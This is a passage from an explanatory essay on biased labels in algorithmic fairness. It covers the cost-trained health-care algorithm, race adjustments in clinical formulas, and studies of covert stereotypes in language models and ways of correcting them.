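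Other fields have the same problem. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) explains that, from reports alone, researchers can estimate only the true rate of assaults multiplied by the chance that a victim reports one. To separate the two, they can use a sample without underreporting or bring in outside estimates, as this study does for both quantities.

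Positive-unlabelled learning deals with a similar case, in which positive labels are reliable but everyone else could be positive or negative. The unfair firm's files are like this because everyone it hired was qualified. One remedy gives more weight to people who were less likely to get a positive label. *PUe* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate each person's chance of getting one, but includes a proof that the estimates can't be completely unbiased.

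A small set of fairer labels is often the best solution. Adriaensen and colleagues use a standard inequality to calculate how many a developer needs to estimate one flip probability:

number of people ≥ ln(2/(1 − confidence)) / (2 × error²).

For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, this comes to about 184 people, and for 5 points, about 738. Each person must belong to the relevant group and have the relevant fair label. If half the female applicants are qualified, an employer would have to assess about 370 women to find 184 who are. By this standard, the exam data had too few failing students to estimate their flip probabilities well.

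As with the trials in the first section, the sample also has to include applicants the firm turned away.

Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, found only four methods, including this one, that explicitly combine neural networks with symbolic rules to reduce bias. They value being able to read the assumptions and change them without redesigning the whole system, which is an advantage over a hidden label whose meaning nobody can inspect. They also credit the method with provable guarantees, but a guarantee based on the program depends on how accurate the program's rates are.

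### Several judges, or a measure the bias didn't touch

Work from 2026 looks for more evidence about the hidden label, for example by having several people judge each case. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, prove that the gap between groups in a majority vote approaches the gap in the true labels as the number of judges grows, if enough judges are competent and their errors are independent. If competent judges are right at least 80% of the time and the rest may always be wrong, more than 62.5% of the judges must be competent.

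Voting can widen the gap between groups when there are few judges and they share a prejudice. If 15 people independently assess borderline applicants, and each approves 50% of the men and 40% of the women, a majority will approve 50% of the men but only 21% of the women, so the gap grows from 10 points to 29. Singer and colleagues therefore add a step that enforces demographic parity on the combined labels, which again raises the question of whether the groups really are equal.

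*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses comparisons between pairs of people. Each evaluator k adds a bias θ_k to the true score of everyone in one group. The method estimates the scores and the biases together by finding the values that best explain the comparisons.

Evaluators' choices can show that one is more prejudiced than another, but not whether they all share a prejudice, because raising every woman's score by one point and lowering every θ_k by one leaves all the comparisons unchanged. Estimating the average bias therefore requires a further assumption.

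A proxy that the bias didn't affect can supply that missing reference point. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of disaster losses, which some American counties report less accurately than others. Sensor readings can serve as proxies because they reflect the damage but don't depend on a county's reporting. The method uses one autoencoder to infer the true severity from the proxies, and another to infer which reports are biased. It then compares biased and unbiased reports of similarly severe disasters to estimate the size of the bias.

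In hiring, the proxy might be a skills test that examiners mark without knowing the candidates' names. If managers gave one group of women an average rating of 6 and gave similar women with the same test results an average of 8, the estimated bias would be −2. The method requires some unbiased ratings for comparison. If the managers marked down every woman, there would be no unbiased ratings of women, and using men's ratings instead would assume that the test measures both sexes equally well.

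To prove that the bias is identifiable, Vishnubhatla and colleagues also assume that the autoencoders have already recovered the hidden variables. Recovering them is the hardest part of the problem, as it is with the infant-health model.

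## A health-care algorithm trained on costs: replacing the label

Hospitals often have two measures of how much care a patient needs. Insurance claims show what the patient's care cost, while diagnoses and laboratory tests show how ill the patient was. A widely used American algorithm tried to identify very ill patients by predicting their costs. Researchers compared its scores with the medical records and found that it passed over many Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected.

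Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex conditions extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Health systems can't afford to offer this to everyone, so they use software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

### Sicker patients with the same score

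*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one such tool's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their claims and medical records. The sample had 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The hospital automatically identified anyone scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The tool used the previous year's claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race.

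At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and vital signs showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Their diabetes was also more severe, by a margin that Obermeyer and colleagues associate with a 30% difference in death rates.

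The score looked fair, however, when judged on cost. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and care for white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore roughly calibrated for cost. Defenders of COMPAS offered the same kind of evidence for rearrest.

Equally sick patients can have different costs because a hospital spends money only on people who get care. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned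 Black patients to doctors, in which those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on white patients and $1,500 on Black patients. A white patient with three illnesses and a Black patient with four each cost $6,000 a year. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives them the same score, so predicting cost more accurately would not correct the bias.

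### What a different label changed

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this share would be 46.5% if there were no racial gap in health at a given score. They calculated this by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill.

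The 46.5% comes from a simulation, and no working model achieved it. The swaps relied on each patient's actual number of illnesses, which a model has to predict. They also went in only one direction, so a very ill white patient below the threshold could never get a place.

In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, all in the same way and without using race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients who scored above the 97th percentile on each model in the held-out test set, which was a third of the data.

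| Label predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. (The commercial algorithm's 17.7% isn't directly comparable, because its developer trained it on national data.) The illness model identified fewer of the most expensive patients, but it captured almost the same share of avoidable costs as the total-cost model. Avoidable costs matter because care management works mostly by preventing crises and raises some other costs, such as primary care.

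Doctors made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. Black patients were 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random from each level of the score. Giving the same number of places to the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the label, to an index combining health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the developer was Optum, which thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading".

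### Why a fairness constraint would not have worked

Demographic parity would have made things worse. Black patients made up 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the algorithm was already selecting about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. Equalizing those rates would have cut Black patients' share of places from 17.7% to 11.9%. The "we're all equal" assumption was false here, since Black patients averaged 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 1.2.

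Equal opportunity would not have corrected the label's flaw, because it would have compared only the Black and white patients whose care turned out to be expensive. It would have left out sick people on whom the health system spent little.

Obermeyer and colleagues changed what the model predicted but kept the training procedure the same. They could do this because the hospital's files contained a better measure of patients' health needs, whereas police files don't list offences that never led to an arrest. They conclude that label biases are fixable, though finding a better label takes detailed knowledge of the field. Their evidence supports this for health care, but a developer with no better measure would still have to rely on assumptions like those behind the hidden-label models.

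### Testing whether a measure captures its construct

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that developers should borrow social scientists' tests of construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to. The paper describes seven aspects of construct validity and uses four of them to criticize cost as a measure of need.

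- Content validity means that a measure covers the construct and nothing else. Cost fails because it reflects access to care as well as health.
- Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't track some other construct. Jacobs and Wallach were suspicious because only 18% of the selected patients were Black, even though Black Americans have worse health on average.
- Predictive validity means that a measure predicts related facts that didn't go into it. Cost fails because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs had different health.
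- Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure, which here included giving less help to sick Black patients.

The 18% figure is weak evidence by itself, since Black patients made up a smaller share of the hospital's patients than of those selected. The comparison with illness is much stronger evidence.

Convergent validity, another of the seven, means agreement with established measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement is worth little if the other measures share the same flaw. The Society of Actuaries compared ten leading risk tools, including this one, on how well they predicted cost, so a tool could score very well while missing people who needed care.

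*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) is more skeptical of these tests, arguing that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label. That is plausible if the evaluator looks at all patients together, because sicker people cost more on average. An evaluator who compared Black and white patients would have found the problem, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, so the test has to include a comparison between groups.

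Coston (2026) turns one of these ideas into a statistical test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The developer names one or more acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable outcome, such as race. The test recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome and compares the average errors. A model passes only if it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the unacceptable one, by more than chance would explain. In an admissions example, the model passed when the unacceptable outcome was gender but not when it was race. Coston notes that failing to pass is inconclusive, since the test can miss a real difference. If a model fails, the developer reconsiders the choice of target instead of applying the usual remedy of adding a constraint.

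Naming race as the unacceptable outcome might not have revealed the flaw in the algorithm trained on costs. Black patients' scores averaged the 52nd percentile and white patients' the 50th, so a patient's race is hard to infer from the score. Naming high cost as the unacceptable outcome and serious illness as the acceptable one would be more useful, but a developer who thought of doing that would already suspect that cost was the wrong label.

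*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 follow-up, presents AEquity, a measure that developers can use to check labels before choosing one. It is based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on AEquity when the label was total cost. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. All the labels still produced differences among lower-risk patients, so the results support using illness rather than cost as the label but do not show that illness is free of bias.

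### When the better label is biased too

A chronic illness appears in medical records only if someone diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* attributes underdiagnosis in medical data to substandard care and barriers to access, which are also among the reasons Black patients cost less. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) adds that diagnoses can depend on a clinician's judgement and local resources.

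Suppose that, in the earlier example, doctors diagnose 90% of white patients' illnesses and 80% of Black patients'. On average, a white patient with 4 illnesses then has 3.6 on record, as does a Black patient with 4.5. Black patients are therefore 12.5% sicker than white patients with the same score, compared with 33% when the label was cost. The new label is better, but it still understates how sick Black patients are relative to white patients. If doctors diagnosed only 60% of Black patients' illnesses, the gap would be 50%, and cost would have been the better label.

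The original finding holds even if doctors missed more illness in Black patients, because the true gap at the 97th percentile would then be larger than the recorded one, which was 4.8 illnesses for Black patients and 3.8 for White patients. The laboratory results also depend less on a doctor's opinion than diagnoses do. But the 84% improvement is in recorded illnesses, so it doesn't show how much undiagnosed illness the new index misses.

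Test results can also be inaccurate or missing. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups, and people who never see a doctor have no results. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers data on illness and cost in which some people's outcomes are missing. It writes the recorded outcome as Z × Y\*, where Y\* is the true outcome and Z is 1 if the outcome was recorded and 0 if not. A person with three illnesses who stays away from doctors is recorded as 0 × 3 = 0. A developer who interprets that zero as good health will rank the person last for help.

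Even a perfect measure of illness would only be a proxy for who would benefit from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that who would benefit is a causal question, like the one about extra care for premature infants. Health systems avoid it by assuming that the people with the greatest needs benefit most, but some very ill patients may gain less from a care coordinator than patients at an earlier stage of illness.

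### Family history of cancer

Poor records can also affect the inputs to a model. Doctors treat a family history of bowel cancer as a reason to screen someone earlier or more often, but previous studies found that white patients' family histories are better known and better documented. If a Black patient's file shows no family history, the reason may be that nobody asked or that the patient didn't know.

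Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults from the American South, 69% of them Black. Black participants were more likely than white participants not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%) and less likely to report a relative with bowel cancer (5.9% against 8.4%). Yet they were slightly more likely to develop the disease within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

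Zink and colleagues built two models from standard risk factors such as age, smoking and past screening. The first left out race, while the second included it and let family history count differently for Black and white people. The table gives the odds of cancer relative to people with no known family history in the first model, and relative to white people with no known family history in the second.

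| | No known family history | Known family history |
|---|---|---|
| Model without race, everyone | 1 | 1.26 |
| Model with race, white participants | 1 | 1.80 |
| Model with race, Black participants | 1.38 | 1.40 |

The model without race averaged two different patterns, giving family history too little weight for white people and too much for Black people. It also underestimated Black participants' risk overall. Including race raised Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%, which could give more of them access to screening. The gain in accuracy was real but very small. The score for Black participants rose from 0.608 to 0.611, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

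Zink and colleagues describe under-reported family history as an important contributor to these results, but missing reports can explain only part of them. Suppose family history multiplies the odds by 1.74 in both groups, as it did for white participants in a simpler model, and half of the Black participants with a family history didn't report it. Those who didn't report it would make up about 6% of the Black participants with no known history, too few to raise that group's risk much. The measured odds ratio would fall to about 1.66, whereas the simpler model put it at 0.98 for Black participants, with a margin of error reaching only 1.29. Mistaken reports, such as naming the wrong type of cancer, would weaken the measured link faster than missing ones. Zink and colleagues found similar results when they recoded the uncertain answers and when they adjusted for education, income and insurance.

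Family history also can't explain much of the change in who counts as high risk, because only 6% of Black participants reported one. Most of the change must come from the higher odds for the rest of them (an odds ratio of 1.38), which Zink and colleagues attribute to factors including unequal screening, access to care and environment. In this model, race therefore makes up for much that the other variables leave out, as well as for poor family history data.

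### The case against race in clinical formulas

Many doctors want race taken out of medical formulas. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, warn that adjusting for race may direct more attention and resources to white patients. In a lung test, for example, suppose a patient breathes out 3 litres, the formula predicts 4, and doctors investigate anyone below 80% of the predicted amount. At 75%, the patient would be investigated. If the formula predicts 15% less for Black patients, a Black patient with the same reading would be at 88% and look normal. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that medical societies have been dropping race from such formulas. In 2023 a panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided against considering race in lung tests, to address the underdiagnosis of lung disease in Black patients.

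Another objection is that including race in a formula encourages doctors to treat racial differences as biological when they may come from pollution, poverty or poor care. Zink and colleagues accept much of this criticism and say that some existing adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs. But they reply that, in their data, removing race would have meant recommending fewer Black people for screening.

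Both sides can be right about different formulas, depending partly on the label. Cancer diagnoses are a fairly good record of who got cancer, although Zink and colleagues also had to check whether missed cases affected their results. With a sound label like this, including race can help a model allow for poor inputs. But if the label is biased, including race can help the model learn the bias. In the hospital that spends $2,000 per illness on white patients and $1,500 on Black patients, a model given only the number of illnesses predicts the same cost for any two patients with four illnesses. If it is also given race, it predicts $8,000 for the white patient and $6,000 for the Black patient, and ranks the Black patient lower. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' finding about neighbourhoods and arrests follows the same pattern, and Zink and colleagues cite it as a reason for caution.

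Leaving race out of a formula is also different from not collecting it. The cost algorithm never used race, but Obermeyer and colleagues could detect its bias only because patients had reported their race to the hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *Excluding race and ethnicity data makes algorithm bias worse* describes a study in *Health Affairs* that recommends estimating race when patients haven't reported it. One established method uses people's surnames and where they live to calculate the probability that they identify with each racial or ethnic group.

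## Language models trained to avoid stereotypes

Obermeyer and colleagues could replace a biased label because the hospital also had records of patients' illnesses. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no separate label to replace. It learns to predict the next word of a text, so the text is both the data and the label. Developers usually filter out the worst of the text, train the model on the rest, and train it further to give better answers.

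Whether this training removes stereotypes depends on which kind of bias one measures. A model shows explicit, or overt, bias when it states a stereotype, for example by agreeing that women are bad managers. It shows implicit, or covert, bias when the stereotype influences its choices, for example when it decides whether Ben or Julia should lead a workshop on management. These terms come from psychology, but here they describe patterns in a model's output and don't imply that it has hidden attitudes.

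### How later training changes the answers

In the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next word. Its error is lowest when these probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "she" follows a certain opening about a nurse 80% of the time, the best prediction is an 80% chance of "she".

The next stage often includes preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to give each answer a reward r, such that the chance of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

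1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

They then adjust the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the size of the penalty. Developers can also use written rules. In Constitutional AI, a method that the company Anthropic described in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, and a model also does much of the comparing.

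Suppose a model gives a stereotyped answer 30% of the time and a neutral one 70% of the time. If the neutral answer earns 3 more points of reward and β is 1, training reduces the chance of the stereotyped answer to about 2%. The same association might also affect how the model ranks job applicants. If nobody compared answers of that kind and the stereotyped and neutral rankings earn the same reward, their original odds remain. Real models apply some of what they learn to new situations, so only testing can show how far the correction extends.

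### The dialect experiment

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024) by varying only how a person wrote. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English or standard American English and never mentioned race. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard version began "I am so happy". The models were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which are now old.

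The researchers inserted each tweet into a phrase such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability that adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy" would come next. One set paired 2,019 tweets with translations into the other dialect that kept the same meaning. Another set contained unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since people who write differently often write about different things. Results from the two sets were broadly consistent.

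The adjectives came from a series of studies, starting in 1933, that asked Americans to pick words describing various ethnic groups. The models' associations with the dialect were more negative than any those studies had recorded about African Americans. But when asked about African Americans directly, most of the models gave more favourable adjectives than the participants in those studies ever had.

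Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no preference training, with its successor, GPT-3.5, to see what effect the training had. The table gives the average favourability of the most strongly associated adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Judging a writer by dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

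The direct answers improved greatly, but the change in the dialect judgments could have been due to chance. The comparison used only nine prompts, so it could have missed a small improvement. The two models may also differ in other ways. Larger models also showed less overt bias but more covert bias, even though they were better at processing the dialect.

Dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and writers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second. These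 trials are unrealistic, but a CV screener could easily encounter dialect, a proxy for race, in an applicant's social-media posts.

Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about overt racism and train against it, but that common preference datasets contain no examples that train a model to treat the two dialects equally. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a reward that doesn't distinguish between two answers leaves their relative odds unchanged.

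Preference training can sometimes reduce biases that nobody asks about directly. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models without later training clearly favoured the writer's own group and disparaged others, but only some of those with it did.

### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

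Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave GPT-4 standard tests for bias. One test asks questions that the information provided can't settle, such as which of two people did something wrong. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly replied that there wasn't enough information.

They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues had earlier adapted to word vectors. The new version works on models whose internals are secret. It gives a model a list of words and tells it to write one of two names or groups beside each. The score is

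(share of one set of words given the stereotyped partner) + (share of the other set given the stereotyped partner) − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even split. In one run, GPT-4 paired five of seven science words with "boy" and five of seven humanities words with "girl", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for the maximum score of 1.

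Bai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, all of which had preference training, on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed 19 of them. The exceptions were negative associations with Asian and Hispanic names. For sexual orientation, the models were biased in favour of gay people.

A weak association can still produce a high score, because the model has to pair every word with one option. If it rates "white" as only slightly more likely for each pleasant word but always picks the likelier option, it still scores 1. Google Translate exaggerated in the same way when it turned a Turkish pronoun into "he" or "she". "Black" and "white" are also colours with their own pleasant and unpleasant uses, so part of that score may have nothing to do with people.

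### Does reasoning help?

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the word test with and without this reasoning. It tested the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias before, 50 times each per model. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
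|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4.1, then o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude improvement is better evidence of reasoning's effect than the one between GPT-4.1 and o3, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models. Reasoning had no such effect on associations unrelated to people, such as the one between "restore" and pleasant words. Apsel and Jones think reasoning may lead the model to apply values it learned in later training, which cover race and gender but not the word "restore". They also warn that the models may score better on this test but remain biased elsewhere.

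Some evidence suggests that models can recognise the test. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, found the abbreviation "IAT" in 16% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning they analysed. In their own test, they tell a model to put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and then give it a name to sort. They count the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's reasoning, much as psychologists time people's responses.

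They ran ten such tests on five models. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B also used more in most tests, though the differences for DeepSeek-R1 were smaller. In the tests on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the instruction matched the stereotype, but it followed the same pattern as the others in the tests on flowers and insects, instruments and weapons, and young and old people.

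This shows that stereotypes affect how the models process a task, but longer reasoning doesn't mean a worse decision. The models were following an instruction to sort the names, and they also needed more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words, so the test may measure how unfamiliar a pairing is.

Evidence from medicine is less encouraging about reasoning. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, gave ten models word tests about patients and doctors. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an average bias score of 0.32, compared with 0.47 for its standard model, but it sometimes defended a biased choice with a plausible medical argument, such as a group's supposed history of not following treatment. Sorich (2026) had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 descriptions of patients with common conditions. o3-mini misrepresented the racial mix of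 patients in 78% of conditions and DeepSeek-R1 in 89%, compared with 67% for GPT-4 in earlier work.

### Stereotypes across many stories

A model that keeps making Jewish characters bankers has a stereotype, though a single story about a Jewish banker isn't evidence of bias. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for such recurring patterns in about 650,000 stories by 23 models from ten companies and other providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Alibaba.

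Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as their religion or income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. With 79 possible facts and 36 situations, this made 2,844 stories per model in each of ten languages. Three other models then extracted the rest of the character's profile from each story. The researchers looked for pairs of traits with a high lift, defined as

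P(trait b | trait a) / P(trait b).

If 5% of all characters work in finance but 12% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 2.4. Le Jeune and colleagues kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They then asked 247 people in Britain whether each one reinforced a harmful stereotype.

All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, along with around 200 harmless ones. Twelve linked being Jewish with finance, and all 23 linked being non-binary with the arts. Larger models did no better, and models that users rated more highly had slightly more harmful associations. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on the same test of ambiguous questions on which GPT-4 had a nearly perfect score.

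The stereotypes also changed with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in at most two of the ten languages. In English, for example, models tended to describe Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. A developer who tests a model only in English will therefore miss many of its stereotypes.

These counts don't measure how accurately the stories reflect the real world. Some associations that the raters considered harmful, such as the one between women and administrative jobs, reflect actual employment patterns. A model could therefore reduce its count by describing society less accurately. The counts also don't measure how a model would treat a real Jewish or non-binary applicant.

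Newer models are much better at avoiding stereotyped statements, but they have not improved steadily on indirect tests. The studies cover only models released by early 2026, and later models may behave differently.

### Do these tests predict decisions?

Critics object that few people will ever ask a chatbot to sort words. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, argues that a model trained on so much text is bound to contain unwanted correlations, so finding a prompt that reveals one isn't surprising. She suggests judging such tests by how likely the task is in real use. Ranking CVs, for instance, is a common use, and researchers can compare a model's bias with that of human recruiters.

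Bai and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by also testing the models' decisions. They had models write short profiles of two people and then assign them roles. GPT-4 tended to recommend candidates with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arabic names for lower-status jobs, and to put Julia in charge of a wedding workshop and Ben in charge of a management workshop. Across all eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes affected decisions, though less strongly than they affected word associations. According to Lee and Lai, the two measures were also correlated.

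These decisions are still artificial, because the model has no real information about either person and has to give them different roles. A model used by an employer would have both candidates' CVs and could recommend both candidates or neither.

Jia and colleagues report that associations predict medical decisions, but their figures are hard to reconcile with that. The table gives average scores (0 means no bias) for two kinds of stereotype and for all six kinds together.

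| | Word associations | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Religion | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| All categories | 0.38 | 0.33 |

In the health insurance test, the association was as strong as the scale allows, but GPT-4o's decisions were slightly biased in the opposite direction. When the researchers matched individual associations with individual decisions by DeepSeek's standard model, the odds ratio for gender was 0.055, meaning that a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a biased decision by 0.055. If the odds were even at a score of 0, a score of 1 would mean only about a 5% chance of a biased decision. The odds ratios for race and for types of health care were also far below 1.

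Jia and colleagues suggest that strong associations trigger the model's safety training while weaker ones do not. They may instead have coded one of the variables backwards. Either way, the printed ratios don't support the claim that stronger associations lead to more discrimination. Their additional test on anonymised hospital case reports gives better grounds for concern, because changing the patient's demographic labels shifted GPT-4o's recommendations in a discriminatory direction in 90% of cases.

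The strongest evidence against relying on association tests comes from a study of hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in signs of race and sex. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men.

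An employer who relied on the word tests would have expected the opposite. So a high association score is a good reason to investigate a model, but an employer can't use it to predict how large the bias in a particular decision will be, or even which group it will harm. Changing the names on real CVs and comparing the results is a much more direct test.

### Comparing the corrections

Changing the training text is the oldest approach. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, studied programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The programs did better when "she" referred to a secretary than when it referred to a physician, with an average gap of 21 points out of 100. The researchers eliminated the gap on this test, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere, by adding copies of the training sentences with male and female words swapped and using word vectors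 with the gender direction removed.

Swapping words in the training text works for narrow tasks where the sensitive words are easy to list. But swapping "he" and "she" doesn't address bias based on dialect, and no simple swap removes the stereotype linking Jewish people with finance. Rewriting the text would also mean training a large model from scratch, which is very expensive.

Preference training is cheaper and has nearly eliminated overt stereotypes on standard tests, but Hullman explains that it is only a partial remedy. It changes a model's responses to prompts like those in the new training data, and users can easily write other kinds of prompts. It also can't remove every difference between groups without losing accurate information, such as the fact that more women than men do yoga.

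Different companies' versions of this training can also have opposite effects. In the study by Lee and Lai, o3-mini refused about 6% of the sorting tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 21%, nearly always in the tests on race. But 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the instruction went against the stereotype, for example by pairing Black people with pleasant words, while 84% of Claude's came when the instruction followed the stereotype.

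Adding instructions to the prompt takes even fewer resources, and their wording matters. In *StereoTales*, telling models to avoid stereotypes tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. Jia and colleagues told GPT-4o to be fair and impartial, which lowered its average association score by 0.26. DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 0.24, but its results varied so much between tests that the drop could be due to chance.

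Having one model check another's output worked better. When GPT-4o reviewed DeepSeek-V3's word pairings, the average score fell by 0.47, although some stereotypes remained. A model can also review its own pairings. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its associations when asked a question like the one in the title. But a reviewer can correct only what it recognises as a problem. Le Jeune and colleagues had their 23 models rate the same associations as the British raters. The models rated stereotypes about income, education, religion and age lower than people did, and those about gender slightly higher.

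These improvements were in word associations, so they may not carry over to decisions. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias prompts worked in simple hiring tests but failed when the tests included realistic details.

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal representations. As a language model reads a CV, each layer of its network represents the text as long lists of numbers, like word vectors. The researchers used artificial examples to find the directions in these lists that correspond to race and sex. While the model ran, they set the component along each direction to a fixed neutral value, so that a man's CV and a woman's had the same value along the direction for sex. The gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1, while the models' general performance changed little.

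This is closely related to removing the gender direction from word vectors, which left much of the gender information in place. The approach probably works better here because the model stays fixed, whereas Belrose and colleagues retrained their classifier after the edit. The bias could return if the employer later trains the model on past hiring decisions.

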